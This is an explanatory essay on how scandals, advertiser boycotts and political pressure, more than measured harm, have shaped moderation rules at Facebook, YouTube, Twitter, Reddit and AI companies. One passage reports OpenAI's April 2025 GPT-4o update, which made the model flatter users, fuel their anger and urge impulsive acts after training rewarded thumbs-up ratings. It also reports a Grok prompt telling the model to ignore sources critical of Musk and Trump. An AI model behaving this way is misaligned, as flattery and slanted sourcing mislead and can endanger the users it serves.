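# How media scandals, rather than measured harm, have shaped content rules on social platforms and in AI products

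## What is a content rule, and how can a scandal be told from a measured harm?

Content rules are the rules that social media platforms and AI companies write on what their users may post and what their AI models may produce. Most are private, so a company can adopt, rewrite or drop them without asking a legislature. Companies have often rewritten them after bad publicity, which is an unreliable guide to harm.

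In September 2016 Facebook's moderators deleted a post by the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland that contained "Napalm Girl", the 1972 press photograph of a naked child running from a napalm attack in Vietnam. The newspaper Aftenposten printed the picture on its front page with an open letter to Facebook's chief executive, and Norway's prime minister reposted it. Facebook restored it after more than a week and a great deal of critical coverage (Gillespie, *Custodians of the Internet*, 2018). It is hard to identify anyone the deletion injured. Fraudulent advertising gets far less attention, though Meta, Facebook's owner, removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, a figure its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gave in a single sentence.

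Facebook was following its usual practice when it removed the photograph. Trainers used the image to teach moderators what to delete, according to a Reuters report that Gillespie cites. In *The New Governors* (2018), the legal scholar Klonick, citing Dave Willner, a former head of Facebook's content policy, thinks the company had probably removed it thousands of times before. As far as she could tell, Facebook had never reinstated it after those earlier removals; the 2016 case was different because of who had posted it.

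### Where a rule can change

Outsiders can read only a platform's published standards. These usually come as two documents, a contract (the terms of service) and a plainer list of what the site forbids (the community guidelines). A company can post new wording the same day it settles on it, and people notice. Meta rewrote the hate speech section of its standards on 7 January 2025. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) recorded the changes for the Open Terms Archive, including the removal of every reference to offline violence.

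But the published text is only part of the rule, and it sometimes comes after the practice it describes. Klonick found that Facebook had internal instructions for moderators before it had public standards. Willner wrote most of the first full draft of those instructions, about 15,000 words, in 2009. Facebook introduced a policy of marking some news stories as "disputed" in December 2016, but ten months later Gillespie could find no mention of it in the community standards.

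Large changes are easiest to miss when they are made in enforcement. The Star's *YouTube loosens rules guiding the moderation of videos* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, describes one. YouTube used to remove a video on a matter of public interest if a quarter of it broke the rules. From 18 December 2024, its moderators left such videos up unless more than half did. The company made the change through training material without announcing it, and the public learned of it the following June. Meta made a similar change in its January 2025 overhaul, when it retuned its automated systems to look for severe violations, such as those involving drugs and terrorism, and to leave lesser ones until a user complained. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* suggested that this change, though it sounded dull, might matter more than any other in the overhaul.

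A platform can also leave a post up but cut off its ad revenue or reduce its audience. Advertising eligibility rules determine whether a post or site may carry ads. Google's Blogger, for example, allowed sexual content but barred adult blogs from running ads. Ranking and search determine who comes across a post. Tumblr, the blogging site, at one point showed a health message to people who searched for pro-anorexia terms but left the posts on the site. A company can change either kind of setting at any time. The person who posted may notice a drop in earnings or views, but other users see little sign of the change.

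AI products have their own layers of rules. A usage policy tells customers what they may not do with the product. A model behaviour policy, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution, says how the model should respond. Both kinds of policy are public, and a company can edit them quickly, but editing the text does not by itself change the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what the model does now, and that training may lag behind the text.

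Training gives a model its behaviour, so the behaviour can change while the written rules stay the same. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them into impulsive acts. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged this. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the problem to the reward signals, the scores that steer a model during training. The company had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, combined with other changes, weakened the signal that had limited flattery. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it.

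The repair roughly shows how quickly each layer can be changed. Late on the Sunday after release, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Building a better model takes longer; GPT-4o had received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in roughly its first year. Companies differ in how visible they make their system prompts. xAI leaves the prompts of its Grok model open, so users spotted an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI reversed it at once, as Fortune (2025) reported.

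Output filters work on the conversation as it happens. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, which are versions of Claude designed to detect particular kinds of violation. They can trigger extra instructions to the main model or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it from answering. Some run on written prompts, which the company can presumably rewrite as fast as any other prompt, and others need their own training. Access limits control who can use what. Anthropic can close an account or switch off a tool for users who show signs of misuse, and it also lets some users reach models without certain filters. A user who gets a refusal can rarely tell which layer produced it.

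Increasingly, the same company runs both a social platform and AI tools. For *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), Gao, Ahmed and colleagues examined 40 popular social platforms in the spring of 2025 and found that just over two-thirds stated rules on AI-made material. Some platforms extended their existing standards to it. Others required labels, restricted earnings from it, or put safeguards on AI tools they had built into their own sites.

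### Scandal, measured harm and prevalence

A scandal is an event or disclosure that draws wide, condemning news coverage of a company, regardless of how much harm it did. The definition doesn't require serious harm because that would settle in advance whether scandals track harm. A scandal may involve a death, or it may involve mostly offence and embarrassment, as with the historically inaccurate pictures of people that Google's Gemini produced in 2024. Measured harm is harm that someone has estimated by a stated method, from data on how many people it affects and how badly. An event can be a scandal and also cause measured harm. A harm that nobody has measured may still be large, so the lack of an estimate is little evidence of its size.

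Platforms most regularly measure prevalence, the share of all views (or posts, or conversations) that contain a given kind of content. Facebook (2019) compared it to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. The company draws a sample of views, labels the ones that show forbidden material, and reports the proportion. Because it samples views rather than posts, a post that a million people see is a million times more likely to enter the sample than one that a single person sees.

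Suppose a site holds 1,000 posts, of which ten break a rule. Each of the 990 harmless posts gets 1,000 views, and each of the ten bad ones gets ten. Bad posts are 1% of posts but about 0.01% of views. If one of the ten goes viral and collects 100,000 views, prevalence (the share of views that go to bad posts) jumps to about 9%, even though the number of bad posts has not changed.

Real figures are far lower. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, or about 20 views in every 10,000. Someone who looks at 200 posts a day would see one such post every two or three days if the posts were spread evenly, which they are not. Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views in early 2025, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment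 after policy changes*. An increase of a hundredth of a percentage point means 100,000 more such views in every billion.

Prevalence has two weaknesses as a measure of harm. First, it depends on the people doing the labelling. Adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% of views in late 2025, which Meta attributed to a change in how it trained its reviewers. Second, it depends on the rule itself. Facebook's *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* (2020) counted views of content that broke the company's own hate speech policy, and found 10 to 11 in every 10,000. A company that uses this method and narrows its policy will report less hate speech even if people see the same posts.

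### Expected harm

Exposure is only one part of harm. A fuller estimate multiplies three terms:

**expected harm = people exposed × chance that exposure injures a person × severity of the injury**

If ten million people see a fraudulent advertisement, one in a thousand falls for it, and each victim loses $500, the expected harm is 10,000 victims and $5 million. Calculating harm this way can prevent people from overestimating it when a case is frightening but rarely hurts those exposed, or underestimating it when a case is dull but reaches a huge number of people.

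None of the three is easy to measure. The number of people exposed can't be calculated from prevalence alone, because 20 views in 10,000 could mean that everyone sees a little or that a few people see a lot. For chatbots, the data are private conversations, which Anthropic studies by grouping them into broad topics to protect privacy.

The chance that content causes injury is usually the hardest question to answer. For example, many readers of blogs that present anorexia as a way of life are ill before they find them, so a high rate of illness among readers does not show what the blogs added. Gillespie records disagreement about their effects. Most observers think such material sustains and spreads eating disorders. Some researchers, without dismissing the danger, find that the sites also give isolated people support, and others warn that bans push them further out of reach. Settling the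 matter would require comparing readers with similar people who never saw the blogs.

Comparing the severity of harms requires a common unit, and there is no agreed one for a lost pension, a month of depression and a death. Anthropic sorts possible harms into physical, psychological, economic and societal harms and harms to individual autonomy, and it weighs the likelihood and scale of misuse when it writes policy. This approach resembles the formula, but the company calls its framework a structured lens and not a formal grading system, so it doesn't produce totals that can be compared.

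### When is a rule incident-driven?

A member of LiveJournal's content policy team told Gillespie that social media rules are like traffic lights, which go up only after someone gets hurt at the junction: "every policy is a controversy". This is a claim about causes. An incident-driven rule is one that a company adopts or changes because of a particular publicised event, and the "because" takes some showing. Three tests help:

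1. The rule followed the event closely.
2. The wording of the rule fits the event.
3. The company, or its records, give the event as the reason.

Timing is the easiest of these to check and the weakest. If a company suffers twelve scandals a year at random times and ignores them when revising its rules, about 37% of its revisions will still fall within two weeks after a scandal. Large platforms are close to this position because they revise constantly; YouTube's spokesperson described continuous updates to its moderators' guidance. Dates can also mislead. YouTube's looser threshold appeared in the news six months after it was introduced, so anyone who dated the change by the coverage might have tied it to the wrong event.

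A change may also be under way before the story breaks. In February 2012 the Huffington Post published a long article on teenagers who used Tumblr to share "thinspiration", pictures and slogans that encourage extreme thinness. The article quoted a Tumblr representative as saying that the company was already taking the problem seriously and looking for expert advice. Two weeks later Tumblr announced a stronger policy against promoting self-harm, and about two weeks after that the new rule was in its guidelines. The timing alone doesn't show that the article caused the change. Gillespie allows that an outcry may push managers into a rule, or may give them "permission" to make a change they already wanted.

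The second test does not show that the article prompted Tumblr's rule, because the rule's wording fits an older problem just as well. Yahoo began removing pro-anorexia sites in 2001, and LiveJournal had a self-harm policy by 2008. The test works better when an event is so unusual that nobody would have drafted the rule without it.

The company's own account is the best evidence of the three, though its weight depends on who is speaking and to whom. The "Napalm Girl" case has strong evidence of this kind. According to Klonick, within hours of the front-page letter, Facebook's chief operating officer called the removal a mistake and promised to rewrite the rules to allow the photograph. In late October 2016 Facebook announced a broader exception for newsworthy posts that would otherwise break its standards, but by then its staff were also arguing over whether Donald Trump's campaign statements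 violated the hate speech policy. It is unclear from the public announcement which event led to the exception. Companies also have reasons to present themselves as responsive, or as having planned a change all along, so internal documents deserve more weight than press statements.

All three tests start from existing rules, which skews the sample. Gillespie finds as many cases in which platforms were slow to act or said nothing when criticized, and leaving those out makes scandal look more powerful than it is.

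### Two questions for the evidence

Evidence that a scandal caused a rule doesn't settle whether the rule was a good idea. That depends on two questions that people often confuse, although a rule can do well on one and badly on the other. The first is whether scandals lead to rules about the right problems, which requires comparing different harms. For example, a town may put a traffic light where an accident made the news and do nothing about a worse junction a mile away. The second is whether the rule works, which requires comparing the same harm with and without the rule.

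The self-harm rules of 2012 show why both questions need asking. The problem was arguably serious, and researchers had studied it for years before the Huffington Post covered it. Whether the rules did much about it is disputed. BuzzFeed reported in January 2013 that Tumblr and Instagram had largely failed to remove the material they had promised to ban, that Pinterest still seemed to have plenty, and that Facebook was doing better. BuzzFeed checked only those four platforms, and Gillespie thinks this was probably because press coverage had already tied them to the issue. Of the other platforms whose guidelines he read, only LiveJournal and Medium addressed self-harm as specifically, although the same pictures could appear on sites without such a rule.

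## How did public outcries come to shape social platforms' rules?

In mid-2006 YouTube employed sixty people to review every video that its users flagged. Ten of them worked in shifts around the clock, removing animal abuse, blood, nudity and pornography according to one page of bullet points. Facebook's moderators also had about a page of rules, which Dave Willner remembered as a list of "things like Hitler and naked people". Charlotte Willner, who moderated there before he joined, recalled most of her training as "Feel bad? Take it down". Klonick interviewed both Willners and other early staff, and used internal documents to trace how these lists became rulebooks.

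### From one page to eighty

Most of the growth had little to do with scandal. Vague instructions work, though not very well, when the moderators are a few dozen young Americans with similar tastes. Willner thought that even forty college students told to delete racist speech would disagree about what was racist. From 2009 Facebook also hired moderators through contractors abroad, and its users were becoming just as varied. So Willner based the rules on things a stranger could see instead of on judgments. He said moderators could consistently delete photos of orange hats, but not photos of ugly clothes. Jud Hoffman, who ran the policy team, did the same for violent threats. Under his test, moderators removed any post that specified three of four elements (time, place, method and target).

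YouTube's page of rules became a six-page booklet within months, and its staff kept adding to it, often with exceptions. Facebook's internal rules eventually passed eighty pages. The changes listed in one edition included the rules on animal insides, bodily fluids and how to tell the flag of the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, from that of Kurdistan. Few of these changes look like responses to a front-page story, although a list of topics isn't enough to rule that out.

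Journalists sometimes got a rule changed by informing a company rather than shaming it. In 2007 YouTube took down a video of four men beating a prisoner. The video had no title, and Nicole Wong, the lawyer in charge of the site's policies, had no way of knowing what it was. Reporters and protesters then explained that an Egyptian activist, Wael Abbas, had posted it to expose police abuse. Wong's team restored the video and wrote another exception to the rule against violence.

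Klonick counts press coverage as one of four outside influences on platforms' rules, alongside governments, civil society groups and user reports, but thinks it has no major role by itself. In her view, platforms respond when it comes with collective action by users or the involvement of a public figure. Facebook began to draw criticism for deleting breastfeeding photographs in 2008, and women whose pictures it had removed campaigned on the site and in the press. The company changed its practice over the following years. It also gave way after complaints about a photograph of a gay kiss, its demand that users go by their real names, and, in 2010, its removal of pictures of a doll's nipples.

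Twitter's early rules promised not to censor users except in limited circumstances, and according to Klonick the company built no internal process for reviewing posts. In 2014, the GamerGate campaign directed threats and abuse at women in the video game industry, much of it on Twitter. In 2015, the company banned the promotion of violence against people because of traits such as race, sex or religion, and banned sexual images posted without the subject's consent. The outcry probably contributed to these changes, but so did commercial pressure. Twitter's growth was stalling and many people blamed the abuse, which gave the company a reason to act even without the headlines.

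### The cycle of shocks and exceptions

*Public Platforms*, by the communication scholars Ananny and Gillespie, describes how such an outcry usually runs. It starts with an incident that makes people notice how a platform works and object to it. The incident may be a post, a press exposé, or an event outside the platform. In October 2012, for example, Hurricane Sandy closed New York's subway, demand for Uber's cars jumped, and the company's pricing algorithm reportedly more than doubled many fares. Indignant passengers complained to Uber and on Twitter that the company was exploiting a disaster, and the press then amplified the complaint. Ananny and Gillespie observe that commentators often have a broader grievance ready at this stage and are waiting for an incident that lets them raise it.

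Next, the company makes an exception. Uber at first defended the higher fares as a way to get more drivers onto the road, but on 1 November it dropped them and went on paying its drivers double, at a reported cost of $100,000. Finally, attention fades. In this case, though, New York's attorney general kept pursuing the issue, and in 2014 Uber agreed to cap its fares in emergencies below the level of the three most expensive days of the previous two months. It applied the cap across the United States but not abroad. The cycle began again that December, when a gunman took hostages in Sydney, people fleeing the area called for cars, and fares rose to as much as four times the usual rate.

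Ananny and Gillespie give several reasons why public outcries are a poor way to govern platforms. An outcry focuses on one company and one incident, even if the same thing is happening elsewhere. Because each user sees a personalised service, nobody can easily tell how common a problem is. Anger may also fade once a company apologises, and support for more lasting regulation may fade with it. An exception can also strengthen the usual rule, since people who argue about fares during a hurricane have tacitly accepted surge pricing on other days. Someone must then decide when the exception applies. When a blizzard approached New York, Uber waited for the government to declare an emergency.

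However, they treat outcries as expressions of a "moral economy", a shared sense that ordinary commerce has limits, rather than as mindless anger. They borrow the idea from the historian E. P. Thompson, who studied English food riots. Uber's passengers accepted that prices rise with demand but thought that people escaping danger deserved different treatment. Measuring harm can't replace that judgment, because it would show what passengers paid but not whether the price was fair.

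Besides exceptions, shocks can produce changes that affect every user every day. After accusations in 2018 that false rumours on WhatsApp had led to mob violence, the Facebook-owned messaging service cut the number of times a user could forward a message from twenty to five. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it limited forwarding of the most widely shared messages to one chat at a time. Gillespie, Aufderheide and colleagues (2020), in *Expanding the debate about content moderation*, call the later step a classic case of governance by shock. WhatsApp said the earlier measures had reduced forwarding by 25% worldwide, but outsiders can't check the figure because only the company has the data.

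### Four outcries

For years Reddit tolerated r/jailbait, a user-run forum that collected sexualised pictures of underage girls. In September 2011 Anderson Cooper attacked the company for this on his CNN programme. According to The Daily Dot's *Anderson Cooper boosts visibility of teen-girl pics*, the publicity brought about 130,000 extra visitors the next day and more than 1,000 new subscribers over the weekend. Reddit banned the forum less than two weeks after the broadcast.

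The ban's timing fits the view that CNN's coverage prompted it, but its wording fits poorly. Reddit replaced the pictures with a notice that the forum had been banned for "threatening the structural integrity of the greater reddit community", The Daily Dot reported, and announced no rule against such pictures. The company's own account is also evidence against CNN's influence. Its general manager, Erik Martin, blamed the forum's new moderators and their unruly past, according to The Daily Dot's *Ban on r/jailbait goes international*. One moderator said instead that Reddit acted because staff had confirmed that users were exchanging child pornography. Martin had an obvious reason to play down the content, because conceding the point would have invited demands to close other forums.

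Those demands came anyway, and on 12 February 2012 Reddit banned sexualised content involving minors across the site. In a post that VentureBeat quoted, its administrators wrote that they were "protecting reddit's ability to operate by removing this threat". The rule addressed the problem Cooper had raised, but it came more than four months after his broadcast. CNN's broadcast probably hastened the closure of one forum, but the general rule owed at least as much to the legal and commercial danger of hosting the material.

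Facebook's reversal over "Napalm Girl" passes all three tests, though its later exception for newsworthy posts is harder to attribute. Before the front-page letter, the company had suspended Egeland twice and told Aftenposten to remove or pixelate the picture. Gillespie recounts that in 1972 an editor at the Associated Press first rejected the same picture because the girl was naked, and the agency released it only after agreeing not to send out a close-up of her alone. The agency's editors had to decide about one picture, but Facebook needed a rule that thousands of moderators could apply to every picture of a naked child. Its existing rule was defensible for nearly all of those pictures.

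In the third case, on 15 March 2019, a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook Live. On 14 May Facebook introduced a "one strike" policy, under which a user who broke one of its most serious rules would lose access to Live for a set period, such as 30 days. Guy Rosen, the vice-president who announced the policy, cited the attack as the reason. Facebook took longer to act than the companies in the other cases, but it announced the policy one day before the leaders of New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call in Paris. Facebook signed the Call, a set of commitments on terrorist content. The timing suggests that the company was responding to governments as well as to public horror.

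The wording only partly fits the event. The policy restricts people who have already broken a serious rule, so someone with a clean record could still broadcast a murder. It also applies to live video, but Facebook reported fewer than 200 views while the attack was under way. In the next 24 hours, it removed about 1.5 million copies of the video, about 300,000 of which had got past its upload filters. People altered the copies to defeat hashing, which gives a known file a digital fingerprint that software can recognise. If exposure to the video was the main harm, the copies mattered far more than the live broadcast. To address the copies, Facebook also improved its matching and funded $7.5 million of research into manipulated media. Limiting Live might still do some good that view counts don't measure, if the prospect of an audience encourages attackers.

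On 14 October 2020 the New York Post published a story based on emails that it said came from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, whose father was then running for president. Twitter stopped users from posting the link and locked the Post out of its account, citing a 2018 rule against distributing hacked material. Republican politicians accused the company of interfering in the election, and many journalists worried that the rule could block reporting on leaks. The next day Vijaya Gadde, the head of legal and policy, announced that Twitter would remove hacked material only if the hackers or people working with them had posted it, and would label other such posts. Two weeks later Twitter changed its practice again to let the Post return without deleting its tweets.

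This is the clearest incident-driven rule of the four. Twitter acted within about a day, the new wording covered exactly the situation of a newspaper reporting on material from someone else, and Gadde said the company was responding to feedback from the previous 24 hours. In June 2020, Twitter had used the same rule to ban Distributed Denial of Secrets, a group that publishes leaks, after it released a large collection of American police files. Press freedom advocates objected, but Twitter kept both the ban and the rule. Much the same principle was at stake in both cases, but in the later one the complainants included senators, three weeks before an election. This fits Klonick's view that platforms listen to complaints from people with power.

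Four famous cases can't show how often outcries succeed, which researchers have tried to measure for Reddit.

### Pressure to loosen

Twitter's change removed a restriction. Outcries can loosen rules as well as tighten them. Many begin with something horrible that a platform left up, but the complaints over "Napalm Girl" and the breastfeeding photographs were about removals, and they ended with Facebook allowing more. Whether rules tighten or loosen depends on who is angry and about what. The source of the pressure varies too. During the controversies of late 2017, Axios' *Social media chaos forces tech giants to rethink their standards* matched Facebook's changes to pressure from lawmakers, Twitter's to pressure from users and YouTube's to an advertiser backlash.

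Meta's overhaul of January 2025 is the largest loosening so far. The company cut back its hate speech rules and ended its US fact-checking programme. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, described the recent election as a cultural tipping point towards free speech. In his account of how the old rules arose, the press wrote constantly about misinformation after Donald Trump's victory in 2016, and Facebook tried to address those concerns. In August 2024 he had written to a Republican committee chairman that Facebook should not have reduced the spread of the laptop story while it waited for fact-checkers.

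No single scandal explains the overhaul. Meta announced it two months after Trump's election and two weeks before he took office. Trump had threatened Zuckerberg with prison, and when a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to those threats, he said "probably". Zuckerberg had reason to present a political concession as a return to principle, though he may have disliked the old rules all along. The case is better evidence that rules follow political power than that they follow scandals. It also supports Ananny and Gillespie's warning that a company can later undo whatever it conceded under pressure.

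### Why one event can move an agenda

Political scientists had studied this pattern in governments long before social media existed. Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems get more attention than others from the public and from officials. In a study of the 1968 American presidential campaign, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most. The voters' ranking almost exactly matched how much news coverage each issue received. The correlation doesn't prove that the coverage shaped the voters' priorities, but later experiments that altered what people saw on the news supported that explanation.

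A focusing event is a sudden occurrence that pushes a problem up the agenda. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes and oil spills, defined it as rare, harmful or potentially harmful, and known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. Christchurch fits this definition but "Napalm Girl" doesn't, so a scandal can change a company's agenda without the harm Birkland had in mind. Conversely, a danger that builds up gradually can cause harm without prompting quick action. Facebook was slow to act on incitement against the Rohingya in Myanmar, though activists had warned it for years.

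John Kingdon, another political scientist, added that officials and advocates often develop proposals before a crisis and wait for a problem to attach them to. The crisis then briefly opens a "window" in which they can get their proposals adopted. This would explain how Tumblr could draft its self-harm rule so quickly. Companies can also use the window faster than legislatures can. Twitter rewrote its hacked-materials rule overnight, while a bill has to pass committees and votes, which gives opponents time to object and people time to calm down.

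Research priorities have shifted with the same events. Gillespie and eight other scholars complain in *Expanding the debate about content moderation* that the 2016 election made misinformation the leading concern, the Christchurch attack replaced it with hate and domestic terrorism, and the pandemic brought misinformation back. They also think Facebook has become a stand-in for all platforms. A law written with Facebook in mind will probably also apply to much smaller services, which may find it harder to afford compliance.

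### Judging cases or judging systems

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2022) criticises what she calls the standard picture of moderation, in which a platform works like a court, applying rules to one post at a time and hearing appeals. She argues that on a large platform the most important decisions come earlier, when the company designs its software and chooses which mistakes to risk. In an interview for Hendrix's *The Sunday Show* (2022), she estimated that Facebook had taken down something like 300,000 items since the conversation began, too many to get every one right.

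Her example was a ban on advertisements for face masks early in the pandemic. While enforcing it, Facebook also took down posts from volunteers who were sewing masks. A looser filter would have spared the volunteers but let through more sellers of counterfeit masks. A newspaper story about one blameless volunteer or one fraud can make a filter look foolish or negligent, but it doesn't show which setting is better. That depends on how many errors of each kind a setting produces and how much harm each error does.

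Complaints are a skewed sample of moderation errors. Facebook's Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its decisions, once reported twenty times as many appeals from people whose own posts had been removed as from people who wanted someone else's post removed. Douek saw no reason to think that Facebook was twenty times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up, since people care more about their own posts. She proposed that platforms publish yearly moderation plans and submit to audits, with a government agency to oversee them.

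In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023), Klonick replies sharply that the standard picture does not exist in the scholarship. She says that Douek built it from eight works without explaining the choice, and that several of them, including Klonick's own article *The New Governors*, already describe moderation as a complex system. If lawmakers are fixated on famous cases, she blames the media or the lawmakers themselves. She and Douek agree more than her tone suggests, since both believe that high-profile cases get too much attention and that correcting individual errors is an inadequate remedy.

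Klonick and Douek differ more on what to do with the cases. Klonick argues that individual decisions are part of the system and that understanding it requires studying them. The "Napalm Girl" case supports her, because one deletion exposed a long-standing instruction. But the exposure took so long that the case is less encouraging as a way to correct rules. An audit might have found the problem sooner, but an auditor needs a standard for good moderation. Douek concedes that "quality" is contested but thinks regulators should still try to define it. Klonick thinks it is dangerous to let a government agency enforce such a vague standard on speech.

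## What changed when advertisers and payment companies withdrew?

Most large social platforms depend on advertising revenue, so advertisers can press them to change by threatening to stop buying advertisements, even without agreeing on what good moderation is. Companies buy much of this advertising through automated auctions, where they bid for a type of viewer rather than choosing the page or video. A car maker may therefore learn from a newspaper that its advertisement ran before an extremist's sermon.

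Advertisers usually start to withdraw after a reporter searches for offensive material, finds an ad beside it and asks the brand for comment. The brand loses little by pausing its ads, since it can reach the same people elsewhere for a few weeks, and staying risks a second story. Other brands then leave to avoid being asked why they stayed. To win them back, the platform changes which material can earn money. Advertisers use the term "brand safety" for keeping their ads away from content that might embarrass them.

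Pressure from advertisers favours rules about which content ads appear beside. Someone who watches a terrorist recruitment video is in the same danger whether or not a shampoo ad runs first. Removing ads cuts off the video makers' income, which may discourage some of them, and an advertiser's complaint may lead the platform to delete the video as well. But the platform can satisfy the advertiser just by keeping the ad away from the video. Private messages carry no ads, so abuse there never produces a screenshot that embarrasses an advertiser.

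### YouTube in 2017

In February 2017 The Times of London found ads from dozens of major companies and parts of the British government next to Islamic State videos and other offensive material. The Guardian pulled its advertising in mid-March, and the BBC, Channel 4 and several government departments quickly followed, Fortune (2017) reported. Ministers summoned Google, YouTube's owner, to explain itself. The government would resume advertising once Google assured it that its messages would appear somewhere safe and appropriate, according to The Independent's *UK Government pulls all its ads from YouTube*.

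Marks & Spencer, HSBC and McDonald's stopped their ads too. Within about a week, some 250 British advertisers had left, according to B&T's *Is The YouTube Boycott Merely A Case Of Good Old Fashioned Google Bashing?* Britain was Google's largest market outside the United States and brought in $7.8 billion in 2016, nearly 9% of its parent company's revenue. Reuters' *Google Apologizes After YouTube Content Fiasco* (2017) quoted the analyst Brian Wieser, who expected Europe's media owners to be "all too happy" to publicise further failures. As far as anyone has shown, newspapers' reports were accurate, but newspapers compete with Google for advertising and so had a commercial reason to keep looking for failures.

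Google announced changes on 21 March, four days after the government's withdrawal became public. In *Expanded safeguards for advertisers*, Schindler (2017) apologised to brands on Google's behalf and promised to remove ads more effectively from content that attacked people over traits such as race or religion. By default, ads would run only on a safer selection of content, and brands could opt in to a wider one. Advertisers could exclude a site or channel from all their campaigns at once, and Google would soon start resolving their complaints within hours. Schindler also said that YouTube was reviewing what content it allowed on the site, but nearly everything he announced concerned where ads ran.

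These changes meet all three tests for an incident-driven rule. Later changes had more mixed origins. In April Google widened the hate speech policy for websites that carry its ads. Its head of publisher policy told Marketing Land that his team had noticed increasingly aggressive language online and had carried out a full review, according to MarTech's *Google expands AdSense hate speech policy, launches page-level ad removal capabilities*. In June YouTube added hateful content, demeaning content and the misuse of children's cartoon characters to its list of material unsuitable for advertising. Videos in these categories could stay on the site without earning ad revenue.

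From 6 April 2017, YouTube also required channels to have 10,000 lifetime views before they could earn money from ads. YouTube (2017) said the rule was meant to deter people from copying other creators' videos, and did not mention the boycott. But Schindler had promised advertisers two weeks earlier that their ads would run only on legitimate creators' channels, so the rule probably also served to reassure them.

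In January 2018 YouTube raised its threshold for earning ad revenue to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. YouTube (2018) told creators that the change would protect them from spammers and impersonators, while Google (2018), writing with advertisers in mind, said that ads needed to run alongside content that reflected their values. Two weeks before the announcement, Logan Paul, who had about 15 million subscribers, had posted a video showing the body of a man who had died by suicide in a Japanese forest. No threshold of this kind could have affected a channel that large. YouTube admitted that a single large channel could also damage advertisers' view of the site, and it offered conversations with creators to address that problem.

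The company said that of the channels that fell below the new threshold, 99% had made less than $100 in the previous year and 90% had made less than $2.50 in the previous month. It did not give the number of channels, so outsiders can't work out the total loss. The figures also leave out larger channels that kept their eligibility but lost ads on particular videos. Many of their owners reported sharp falls in income in the spring of 2017, which they called the "adpocalypse". Creators received 55% of the revenue from ads shown before their videos (Huddleston, 2017, *YouTube Is Making it Harder for Fake Channels to Make Ad Money*), so they shared directly in any loss.

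It is hard to tell how much of the fall came from the new rules and how much from advertisers' absence, and the creators who complained were not a random sample. The boycott may have hurt many creators for a few months, but over the whole of 2017 the number of channels earning at least $100,000 rose by more than 40%.

### Comments on videos of children

The next large withdrawal came in February 2019, over a more dangerous problem. Matt Watson, a YouTube creator, showed how a few clicks led to a long run of clips of young girls playing or doing gymnastics. In the comments, users posted sexual remarks and listed the moments when a child's body was most exposed. Disney, Nestlé and AT&T paused their YouTube advertising within days. AT&T had returned only a month earlier, after staying away since 2017. YouTube told Bloomberg that advertisers had spent less than $8,000 on these videos over the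 previous sixty days.

On 28 February YouTube said it would turn off comments on almost all videos of young children, and on videos of older minors that might attract predators. It had already done so on tens of millions of videos. The rule addressed a real danger, because people with a sexual interest in children were using the comments to find each other and point out material. It also ended many harmless conversations, including on family channels that had done nothing wrong.

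But Watson had complained about recommendations as well as comments. In June 2019 The New York Times reported that researchers at Harvard had found YouTube's software gathering videos of children and recommending them to people who had been watching sexual content. YouTube limited recommendations of videos that it thought put children at risk, but declined to stop recommending children's videos altogether because recommendations brought creators most of their traffic. It went further on comments, perhaps partly because a screenshot can show a comment under a brand's ad but not a pattern of recommendations. Turning off recommendations would also have reduced views much more than turning off comments.

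### Do such placements damage brands?

The $8,000 figure suggests that few people saw any one brand's ad on those videos. Whether advertisers were right to worry depends on what hurts them, and much of the research on that comes from companies with an interest in the answer. CHEQ, which sells tools for checking where ads appear, reported in 2018 that people were 2.8 times less willing to associate with a brand after seeing its ad beside unsafe content.

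Stagwell, a marketing group, found no such effect for news. In 2024 it surveyed about 50,000 Americans and found that ads next to stories about crime, politics or inflation did about as well as ads next to sport and entertainment on brand ratings and intent to buy. Stagwell was then campaigning for brands to advertise in news, so it too had an interest in the result. A report about a murder is also far milder than a video celebrating one, so the survey is weak evidence about the material that set off the YouTube boycott.

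In an experiment that Wajeeha Ahmad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, participants chose a gift card from one of several companies. The researchers then told some of them that their chosen company's ads had appeared on misinformation websites, and let them choose again. This group switched to another company significantly more often than the comparison group. They had learned about the ads from the researchers rather than by seeing them.

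If that result holds generally, publicity about an ad's placement does more damage than the placement itself. It would then be sensible for an advertiser to fear a newspaper story about an ad that hardly anybody saw, and to ignore thousands of worse placements that no reporter had found. Because the advertiser's risk depends on press coverage, rules written to reduce that risk will too.

### The Facebook boycott of 2020

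In June 2020 a group of civil rights organisations, including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP, launched Stop Hate for Profit, a campaign asking companies to stop advertising on Facebook for July. More than a thousand businesses joined, among them Unilever and Verizon. The organisers wanted changes to moderation as well as ad placement. Their ten demands included a senior executive for civil rights, outside audits, refunds for ads shown beside content that Facebook later removed, the removal of white supremacist and militia groups, and an end to politicians' exemption from fact-checking.

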